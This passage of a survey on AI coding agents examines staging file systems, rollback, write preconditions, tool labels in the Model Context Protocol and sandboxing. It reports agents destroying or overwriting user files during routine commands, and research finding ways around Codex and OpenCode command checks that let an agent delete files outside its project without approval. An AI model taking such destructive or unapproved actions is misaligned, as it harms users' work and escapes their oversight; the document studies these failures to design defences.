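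| Move reports to archive/2026 | The reports folder moves to archive/2026 | Both files in archive/2026, and no reports folder |

On the real disk, reports still holds its three original files. Ana's review shows that reports would become archive/2026, january.txt would disappear and the contents of february.txt would change. The file march.txt would only move with its folder.

The review compares the starting state with the final state, so it doesn't show that the new february.txt began as january.txt, though the journal still records this. If the script's first three operations had run as a separate command, the agent would then have received a list showing january.txt as modified and february.txt as deleted.

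### Eleven commands with hidden effects

To test whether agents use such lists, Zhong and colleagues prepared 11 small projects in which a routine command does damage that its name doesn't suggest. In three, the agent could find the harmful steps by reading one script. In five, it would have to trace them through a build file or a longer chain of scripts. In the last three, they were inside a compiled program provided without source code.

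| Agent | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Damage in 10. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user. |
| Copilot | Damage in 10. In the other, it read the scripts and asked the user. |
| Gemini | Damage in 9. It failed to run the command in the other 2. |
| Codex | Asked the user each time to let the command run outside its sandbox |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | No damage to the real files. The agent undid the changes itself in 8. |

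Zhong and colleagues don't count Codex's questions as protection, because they showed the command and not its effects.

The real files survived in all 11 tasks by design, since nothing reaches them before the user commits. The eight corrections are better evidence. Without YoloFS, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks, and Zhong and colleagues gave it no extra instruction to look for destructive changes. In one task, a code-formatting program rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent saw this in the list, investigated and returned to the earlier snapshot. It read the script and called it destructive only afterwards. Another task involved a compiled program for finding likely mistakes in code. The agent couldn't read its source, but the list showed two deleted files, which the agent found unusual for such a tool.

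In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent mentioned the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.
- An installer replaced two settings files with standard values for a live system. The agent called the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation".
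- A tool for repairing settings reset two files. The agent read both and took the new contents for repairs.

Each change fitted the command's stated purpose. Whether a change was harmful depended on what the user wanted to keep, which a list of changed files doesn't include. The agent had an exact list of the effects and still kept the changes, so better information about the effects would not have been enough.

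Only the user's review could have caught those three, and Zhong and colleagues didn't test how well users review. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out. After a long session with hundreds of build products in the list, both the agent and the user could overlook a missing file.

Some evidence suggests that seeing changes also helps with ordinary mistakes. *StagedWorkspace* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 57 tasks that involved editing files such as spreadsheets and reports. Three models scored 2.5 to 8.5 points higher out of 100 when they could inspect a list of their changes before submitting. With so few tasks, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

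### Fewer questions on routine work

Staging would be little use if it made ordinary work harder. Zhong and colleagues also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Some of the file paths stayed inside the project, some led outside it and some went through a symbolic link.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed through links | Questions to the user per task |
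|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 95% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 95% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 86% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 63% | 2.2 |

With YoloFS, users got fewer than half as many questions as with Claude Code, but no fewer than with Codex. Codex tried each command in a sandbox first and asked only when that failed, so it needed 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.1 for YoloFS.

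Part of the saving comes from attaching permissions to paths. If Ana allows access to a folder and chooses not to be asked again, her answer covers every command that uses the folder. Codex attaches the answer to the command's text instead, but some of its commands were more than 300 characters long and unlikely to recur. A shorter pattern would match later commands but might allow edits to any file.

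These counts leave out the final review, because the agent doesn't have to wait for it. For someone who gives an agent one small task, the review would cancel the saving. Over a long session, it matters much less. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026), which describes another staging system, estimates the effect from records of 52 real sessions with 28,087 tool calls. A harness that approved familiar commands and edits automatically would have asked for approval on 28.5% of the calls. With staging and a question at each commit, the figure would have been 5.0%. All the sessions came from one organization.

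### Why Git and ordinary snapshots fall short

Many developers use Git to recover from mistakes. But Git tracks only chosen files within a project, and users often tell it to ignore very large files and files that hold passwords. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. According to YoloFS's *Design and implementation*, agents routinely destroy uncommitted work with Git's own commands.

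Some harnesses keep a separate history for the agent. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* saves the project to a second Git repository at every step that changes files, so the user can undo changes without touching the project's own history. But that second repository is in the user's home directory, so the tilde accident would have deleted the snapshots too. Claude Code saves earlier versions of individual files, but Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, point out that these saved versions miss changes made by shell commands, such as those that install packages.

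File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots of a whole directory tree, which capture changes made by shell commands, but the disk must be formatted with one of these file systems. A snapshot also doesn't separate the agent's changes from anyone else's, so a user who restores one from before the agent's mistake loses anything they have written since.

OverlayFS, a layered file system included in Linux, comes closer. It keeps the original files read-only and collects changes in a layer on top. A single layer shows only the combined result of all commands, so undoing one command requires a separate layer for each command. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, OverlayFS failed at about 50 layers. It also must copy a whole file to rename it, whereas YoloFS only changes its map. On a workload based on real development of the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary file system, except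 that it took 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS.

### Undoing only what fails

A simpler design restores the files automatically when a command fails. The sandbox in Yan's *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) sorts commands into safe, forbidden and uncertain. It copies the project before running an uncertain command. If the command ends with an error, the sandbox restores the copy; otherwise, it discards it. The sandbox recovered from all 20 failures that Yan induced.

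Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds, for a 250 MB project. But the reported test times are 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 with it, which is a 39% increase. Most of the extra time is spent copying the project, so the delay would grow with the project's size.

The larger weakness is that the sandbox uses the exit status to decide what to undo. A formatter can delete documentation and still finish without an error, and the sandbox would then discard the only good copy. It would probably have kept the damage in most of the 11 tasks described above. The sandbox can also remove useful files, because a test program normally reports an error when it finds a bug, and any log it wrote to explain the bug would then be removed.

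### If the real files change before the commit

Staging can extend the time between reading a file and writing to it from seconds to a whole session, so the agent's copy has longer to go out of date. If Ana adds a line to a settings file after YoloFS has copied the file to its store, the staged copy lacks her line and overwrites her file when she commits.

Zhong and colleagues describe no check for this and leave conflicts between sessions to other systems. Ana might still notice the problem during the review. It compares the staged file with the real one, so her new line would appear as a line to be removed, but she would have to recognize it as her own.

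Wang and Zheng's BranchFS avoids the conflict by making the original read-only while an agent works. Several agents can try different solutions at the same time in separate branches. The first agent to commit updates the original, which invalidates the other branches because they started from the old files. This works well for an agent trying several repairs on its own machine, but less well for Ana, who couldn't save anything in her project until the agent had finished.

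Hua and colleagues let both sides work. For each edit, their system records a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, of the version the edit was based on. If the accepted file no longer has that hash, the system marks the edit as stale and leaves it to the agent or a reviewer. Any change alters the hash, so even fixing a typo elsewhere in the file would hold up the edit. Zheng and colleagues measured this drawback in version checks.

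Zhao's Aegis OS blocks fewer harmless combinations. It compares the file as it was when the agent started, the real file now and the agent's staged version. If only the agent has changed the file, Aegis OS commits the agent's version. If the agent and someone else changed different lines, it combines the changes. If they changed the same lines in incompatible ways, it refuses the whole commit, including the files without conflicts, so the project never receives only part of a change. It caught the conflict in all ten trials that included one.

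Changes to different lines can still clash. In another ten trials, one agent renamed a function while a second agent added a call to the old name elsewhere in the file. The combined program wouldn't compile. An optional step that compiles the combined version before changing the real files caught the error in all ten trials. But a compiler can't catch every clash. If Ana lowers the free-shipping threshold in the settings while the agent writes a help page that quotes the old one, the help page will be wrong even though both files are valid.

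A short check-to-use race may also remain in Aegis OS, because an editor outside the system could save the file between the last comparison and the write.

### Effects that can't be undone

Returning to an earlier snapshot restores files but can't take back data that has left the disk. If a command has read a password, the program may already have sent it somewhere, and if the password appeared in the output, it is also in the agent's transcript. YoloFS can prompt for permission before such a read, but in the routine tests it let commands use everything in the project without a prompt, so a password file inside the project would need its own rule. YoloFS also doesn't control what programs send over the network.

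Once accepted, a build script that the agent staged can still do damage when it later runs on the real machine, outside the staging system. Aegis OS therefore asks the user to approve changes to build scripts and similar files separately, even if the user has agreed to let other commits through for an hour. Zhao acknowledges that this safeguard doesn't cover ordinary source files, which can hide the same kind of harm.

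*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to the team. Each step looks reasonable alone, and the system can detect the danger only by tracking that the message came from logs containing a key. Cordon stopped the harmful effects in all 45 workflows built to test it, compared with 14 for methods modelled on existing defences.

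Other actions can't wait but can be partly reversed. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent can get a refund for the flight and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it can't recall the confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings at once and holds the email. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the rest and discards the email. In a test, it sent all 500 emails that should have gone out and none of the 500 that should not have.

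Holding back irreversible actions depends on developers classifying each tool correctly, because an email tool marked as reversible would send its message immediately. Holding an email also doesn't work when the agent needs a reply before it can continue. And if two held actions have to take effect together, the first may succeed and the second fail. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no system built on top of the services can rule this out.

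Undoing the creation of a cloud server means asking the provider to delete it, as Yan notes. Deletion stops further charges but doesn't refund the hours already used. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

The agent's record of what it created must also be accurate. Zheng and colleagues point out that a reply can time out after a service has carried out the request. If an agent requests a server and mistakes the missing reply for a failure, it may ask again and create a second one. If it later deletes the one server it has on record, the other keeps running.

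## What would a tool interface need to keep intent and execution aligned?

When an agent asks a tool to write text to config.json, the request doesn't specify whether to create the file, replace it or add to it. If config.json is a symbolic link, the text could replace the link or go into the file it points to. The file may also have changed since the agent read it. The tool and the operating system determine what happens in each case, and the result may not be what the agent assumed.

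Jiang and colleagues define this kind of fault for web pages, and their definition works for files too. They write Bind(*a*, *s*) for whatever an action *a* refers to when the page is in state *s*. If the agent plans in state *s*₁ and acts in state *s*₂, the action reaches the wrong target when

Bind(*a*, *s*₁) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*₂)

An interface can prevent this by fixing the target while the agent is planning, or by rejecting the action if the target has since changed. Neither helps if the agent was wrong about *s*₁, for example because config.json was already a link. In that case the tool has to report to the agent which file it reached.

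### Six requirements and what exists for each

The kernel can already keep a target fixed. When the agent reads config.json, the harness can hold open a handle to the file or its folder, and openat2 or os.Root can confine the lookup to the project. These measures suit programs that finish with a file in a fraction of a second, but an agent may return to one an hour later. The harness would have to keep many handles open, and it would lose them all if it restarted. After a restart, it could compare the file's identifying number with the one it had recorded, but the system may reuse a deleted file's number for a new file.

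Unix also has separate ways to create, replace and append. Exclusive creation fails if something already has the name. In append mode, the kernel adds text at the current end of the file, even if another program has just made the file longer. An agent benefits only if its tool offers these options. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Write tool creates a new file or overwrites an existing one, so an agent that wrongly thinks a name is free can destroy a file. Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models must always read an existing file before overwriting it. Newer models can overwrite a file they haven't read in the session if reading it wouldn't have needed a permission prompt. All models must read a file properly before overwriting it if they have received only part of it, which guards against accidents like the one in which Gemini's agent saved fragments as whole files.

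OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, a file-editing tool for developers, has separate operations for creating, updating and deleting a file. The sample code in its guide uses exclusive creation, so if an agent wrongly believes a file doesn't exist and tries to create it, the agent gets an error instead of overwriting the file. The sample also rejects any path that contains a symbolic link, even one the user made on purpose.

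Systems other than file systems commonly let a program change an item only if it still has a given version. Zheng and colleagues list three examples. A web request can carry an If-Match header, which tells the server to act only if the item's version tag matches. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many machines, has a similar field called resourceVersion, and DynamoDB accepts conditions with a write. The only such condition ordinary file systems support is exclusive creation, which creates a file only if nothing already has its name.

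These services check the condition and make the change in one atomic operation. On a local disk, a harness can compare the file with its record and then rename a new version into place, but someone could save the file between those two calls. Linux comes close to a single operation because it can swap two file names in one step. The harness could swap in its version, check the file it replaced, and swap back if that file wasn't the expected one. Other programs might briefly read the wrong version, but the harness would still have both files.

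When conflicting changes are accidental, a separate check just before the write may be nearly as safe as combining the check and write into one atomic operation. When Zheng and colleagues let changes arrive at random, at most 0.2% of writes with a separate check were unsafe. Without any check, the figure reached 66% in one of the busiest settings. Atomicity matters more when something times its changes to fall between the check and the write.

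Finally, a report should state the resolved target and what changed there. The basic calls for writing a file return little more than success or failure, but a harness that holds a handle to the file can usually get its current path from the operating system. OpenAI's sample instead reports "Updated" followed by the path the model requested. That path is normally right because the sample refuses links. If a developer removed this restriction to support linked folders, the reports would repeat the agent's mistake about which file had changed.

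| Requirement | Existing mechanism | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A target resolved once and then held | File handles, openat2, os.Root | Handles that survive a restart, and deletion through a handle on Unix |
| A choice between create, overwrite and append | Exclusive creation and append mode | Tools that make the agent choose |
| A choice between a link and what lies behind it | Flags and calls that act on the link itself | The same |
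| A precondition on the version | If-Match, resourceVersion, DynamoDB conditions | None for existing files in ordinary file systems |
| One atomic operation to check and act | Conditional writes in databases, exclusive creation | None for replacing an existing file, though Linux's swap comes close |
| A report of the resolved target and the change | Paths looked up from handles, YoloFS's lists of changes | A standard format that tools must fill in |

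### Two agents and one settings file

Suppose config.json in Ana's project contains a free-shipping threshold of 100 and a contact address. Ana asks one agent to lower the threshold to 50 and another to update the address. Each agent makes its change by rewriting the whole file.

| Step | Unconditional write | Write with a precondition |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent reads the file | It receives version A | It receives version A, and the harness records the version |
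| The second agent saves the new address | The file is now version B | The file is now version B |
| The first agent writes its text | The threshold is 50, but the old address is back | The harness refuses, because the file is no longer version A, and returns version B |
| The first agent continues | It reports success | It changes the threshold in version B and writes again, on condition that the file is still version B |
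| Result | The second agent's work is gone | The file has both changes |

With the unconditional write, both agents report success and neither has a reason to check again. The second agent's report was true when the agent made it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built such a precondition into STORM, a system for teams of coding agents. Each read returns a version number, and each write must declare the version it expects. STORM's rule is stricter than the one in the table because it refuses a write if any file the agent has read has since changed. The refusal includes the current text, a list of what changed, and the names of other files that have changed since the agent read them. The agent also gets a short reservation on the file so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's work.

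With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents using STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests across 16 Python projects with missing code. The average was 63.8% when agents worked in separate copies and merged them afterwards, and 66.4% for a single agent. With the other two models, the single agent had a slightly higher average than STORM, although STORM passed more tests in total. STORM's agents also see each other's work immediately and leave comments about what they intend, so its results can't be credited to the preconditions alone.

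### How much should a precondition cover?

Claude Code's edit tool would have avoided the refusal in this example and kept the new address, because the line with the threshold was the same in both versions.

But suppose the second agent had changed the shop's currency from euros to yen. The threshold line would still match, and the first agent would set free shipping to start at 50 yen. A condition on the whole file's version would have stopped the edit, but it would also block edits after harmless changes.

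Zheng and colleagues favour a third option, in which the condition lists the facts that make the action safe. This kind of condition blocked none of the harmless changes in their tests, but it protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of. They tried five dangers that their conditions didn't mention, and all five unsafe actions went through. A version check stopped three of them but missed the other two because the change was elsewhere in the database. In one of those two, a program had started to use an item that the agent was about to delete.

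The same thing can happen in Ana's project if an agent deletes an unused picture just as somebody adds it to a page. Checking the picture's version can't help, because the picture hasn't changed. Zheng and colleagues prevented this with a shared lock that made the deletion and the program that adds references take turns, which added about 0.2 milliseconds. Checking for references as part of the deletion wasn't enough without the lock, because the check missed a reference that another program was adding at the same time.

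For a coding agent, a sensible default would be to check that the passage still matches before a small edit, and that the file's version still matches before an overwrite or deletion. The harness should also let the agent name other files its decision depends on, as an alternative to STORM's rule that every file the agent has read must stay the same.

The harness should track each record's version number instead of relying on the model to repeat it. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. When the harness used the number it had recorded at the time of the read, none did. Phi-4-mini, one of the small models they tested, wrote a different number from the one it had seen in 43.7% of its requests. If another program had meanwhile updated the record to that number, the check passed even though the model had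 read an older version. Larger models may copy the number more reliably, but they don't need to supply it because the harness already has it.

### "This file" or "whatever has this name"

Keeping an open handle to the file, instead of looking it up by name each time, protects against most of the redirections described so far. But many editors save by renaming a new file over the old one. If Ana's editor does this with config.json, the harness's handle still refers to the old file, so the shop's software never loads edits made through it.

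With a log file, either choice can be right. Suppose the shop's server renames shop.log to shop.log.1 every night and starts a new shop.log. An agent halfway through reading the log should continue with the same file, even though its name has changed. An agent looking for the latest errors needs the file now called shop.log. Both requests contain the same path, so the harness can't distinguish them unless the agent can specify which file it means.

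Most edits call for a combination, in which the harness looks up the name when it acts but also checks the text.

| What the agent asks to edit | After Ana's editor replaces config.json | After somebody moves config.json to another folder |
|---|---|---|
| This file | The edit goes into the old file, which has lost its name | The edit goes into the moved file |
| Whatever is called config.json | The edit goes into the new file | The tool returns an error, or edits another file that now has the name |
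| Whatever is called config.json, if its text is what the agent read | The edit goes ahead if the text is the same, and otherwise the tool refuses | The tool refuses, unless a file with the same text now has the name |

The last row is the best default for editing. It allows the edit if Ana saved without changing anything, even though the system now has a different file under that name.

Programming tools don't always let programmers choose whether a reference follows a directory or its name. According to Neil, Go's os.Root follows its directory through a rename on Unix, but on Plan 9, and when Go runs on top of JavaScript, it refers to whatever directory has the original name. After a rename, the same program can therefore act on different directories on different systems.

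For a deletion, the agent normally means the file it inspected, under the name it used, so the harness should require both to match. Unix deletes only by name, but the harness can work around this by moving the file before checking it. It can rename whichever file has that name at that moment into a private folder on the same disk, examine it, and then either delete it or put it back. If Ana's editor saves a new file in the meantime, the new file stays where it is, and the harness must not overwrite it when putting the old one back.

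### Labels that nobody enforces

Many agents get tools from outside programs, called servers, through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server might offer access to a calendar, a database or a folder. Under the current specification, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server can label each tool to indicate whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world.

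These labels are only the server's claims about its tools. In a March post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a server can claim a tool is read-only and "delete your files anyway". The specification therefore requires harnesses to distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. If a tool has no labels, the harness should assume the worst, but some harnesses do this more strictly than others. The maintainers recommend sandboxes and network controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

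A label can also be wrong because of an honest mistake. A developer might mark a report tool as read-only, later change it to save a copy of each report, and forget to update the label.

It is safer to trust a tool's destructive label than its read-only label. According to OpenAI, Codex always asks for approval when a tool is labeled destructive, even if it is also labeled read-only. If the destructive label is wrong, the user answers an unnecessary question, whereas the user may lose files if a harness skips the question because of a wrong read-only label.

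Even an accurate label describes a tool in general, so "destructive" applies equally to deleting one temporary file and deleting Ana's whole project. A Model Context Protocol working group has a draft proposal for checks before a call. In 2026, the group was still considering whether to add labels that vary by call or describe results.

The protocol lets a server publish a format for a tool's results, which the results must then follow. The format could include fields for the tool's effects, such as the resolved path and a list of changes. But the harness can check only that the fields are present and have the right type, so it would not detect an incorrect path.

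The specification has no standard precondition for writes. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision requires servers to state how long the data they return is likely to stay fresh. This is only an estimate. It helps a harness decide when to read the data again, but it doesn't stop a write based on an old copy. A server can add its own field for an expected version, but harnesses won't be programmed to fill it in.

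For approvals, the specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs, so they see the name the agent wrote for the target. The July revision improves on this by letting a server pause a call to ask the user a question. The server could resolve the name first and show the user the actual target. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this for queries that would delete data. After the user answers, the harness sends the original call again with the answer, so the server must make sure it still acts on the target it asked about.

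### Does the shell make careful file tools pointless?

An agent with shell access doesn't need the file tools. A strict edit tool could make things worse if the agent responds to a rejected edit by overwriting the file through the shell.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such restrictions achieve. It defined 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords, each with a target, a set of conditions and a test for whether it has happened. For 13 configurations of Codex, OpenCode and Gemini, it determined which outcomes were possible by any route, and whether the agent could cause them alone or would need the user or a reviewing model to take part.

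| Change of configuration | Outcomes possible before | Outcomes possible after | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, from Build to Plan | 537 | 537 | Nothing, and the agent could still achieve each one alone |
| Gemini, from Default to Plan | 552 | 76 | The agent lost the shell |
| Codex, from Ask for approval to Full Access | 597 | 599 | The share that the agent could achieve alone rose from 53% to 100% |

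OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary file editor, but the agent can still edit files through the shell or by passing the work to other agents.

Chen and colleagues also found ways around the command checks in Codex and OpenCode. The checks relied on the text of a request, which doesn't always show everything the request will do. Codex's sandbox still protected files outside the project, but OpenCode has no sandbox around its shell, so its agent could delete those files without approval. The fix is to enforce the limit on the files themselves.

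These figures show what is possible, not how often it happens. Chen and colleagues also count every outcome equally, although losing a home directory is much worse than most of the others. They may have missed some routes, in which case the agents can do more than the table suggests.

So careful file tools can't contain an agent that also has a shell. They can still prevent many honest mistakes, because an agent trying to avoid overwriting Ana's work will normally accept a tool's refusal and reread the file. The harness needs a sandbox to contain the agent. Of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, Claude Code, Gemini and Copilot leave the sandbox off by default. Codex and Cursor turn it on by default but can fall back to running a command without it, and OpenCode has none.

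The shell also weakens preconditions, because the harness may not have a record of what the agent has read. *CoAgent* (2026) cites a system, S-Bus, that tracked agents' reads through their tools and missed 74% of them while the agents repaired real software faults. Claude Code recovers some such reads by recognizing common commands for displaying or searching a single file. A file system like YoloFS could detect more, since every command's reads and writes pass through it.

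### Models write text, not handles

A language model produces only text, so it can't hold a file handle, but the harness can hold the handle and give the model a label for it. The July revision of MCP adopts this design for all tools that keep state between calls. For example, a shopping tool creates a basket and returns an identifier such as bsk_a1b2c3, which the model must include in later calls. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, this works better than hiding the state in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools.

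Such an identifier lacks the main advantage of Hardy's capabilities. The specification calls it "a name, not a capability", so the server must check on every call whether the caller may use it. The model can also copy it wrongly, as the small models did with version numbers. Long random identifiers make such mistakes fairly harmless, because a wrong one will almost certainly match nothing and produce an error. If baskets were numbered 1, 2 and 3, a copying mistake would put the goods in somebody else's basket.

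For files, the path can serve as the label. The agent would still refer to config.json by its path, and the harness would look up the handle and version it recorded when the agent last read that path. The agent would need to add only what the harness can't work out, such as whether it expects the file to exist and whether it means the particular file it read or whichever file is at that path when the action runs.

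### What a refusal costs

In the database tests by Zheng and colleagues, a version check took about a tenth of a millisecond. Recovering from a refusal takes longer, because the model has to read the new text and plan again. Refusals can be frequent on a busy file. With 16 programs making changes and 70% of those changes harmless, the version check needlessly refused 45.5% of all attempts.

STORM's full test with Sonnet 4.6 cost about $290, while separate copies work out at roughly $210 and a single agent at $66. It took about 13 hours, compared with 8.6 for separate copies. Most of the extra cost over a single agent comes from running several agents, and the STORM paper notes that each point of STORM's score cost less than with separate copies. Refusals save money only if the alternative is repairing lost or conflicting work later.

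A well-written refusal message reduces the drawbacks of refusing an action. Zheng and colleagues tested four messages in cases where the action had become unsafe and any retry would be wrong.

| What the message told the agent | Agents that tried the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with data from a copy that might be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
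| A condition for the action has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value found | 1.6% |

An agent that receives only a version-change error may treat it as a technical hitch and retry with the new number. An error message such as "The snapshot failed validation" gives it a reason to stop. The system blocks the unsafe retries in either case, so the better message mainly prevents wasted attempts.

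### Services without preconditions

Some services, such as web pages and simple web APIs that accept every update, offer no way to attach a condition to a write. The tool can then only check the state just before acting and read the result afterwards. It should also report that the write was unconditional, so that the agent doesn't rely on a protection it never had.

A write condition can also be incomplete if another service handles part of the check. Zheng and colleagues tested a design that asked a separate service for permission, then wrote to the database only if the other facts still held. When they withdrew permission between the two steps, the write still went through. When changes came at random moments instead, at most 0.5% of writes were unsafe. The permission service can fix this by issuing a token that the database checks as part of the write.

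A tool interface also needs a way to keep repeated requests from repeating an action. If a connection breaks before a tool's result arrives, the July revision of MCP requires the harness to send the request again as a new one, which risks duplicates like the second cloud server described earlier. A service can prevent this by accepting a unique key with each request and ignoring a second request with the same key, or by acting only if what was requested doesn't exist yet. If the service supports neither, the tool should report the outcome as unknown, and the agent should look for the first server before asking for another.
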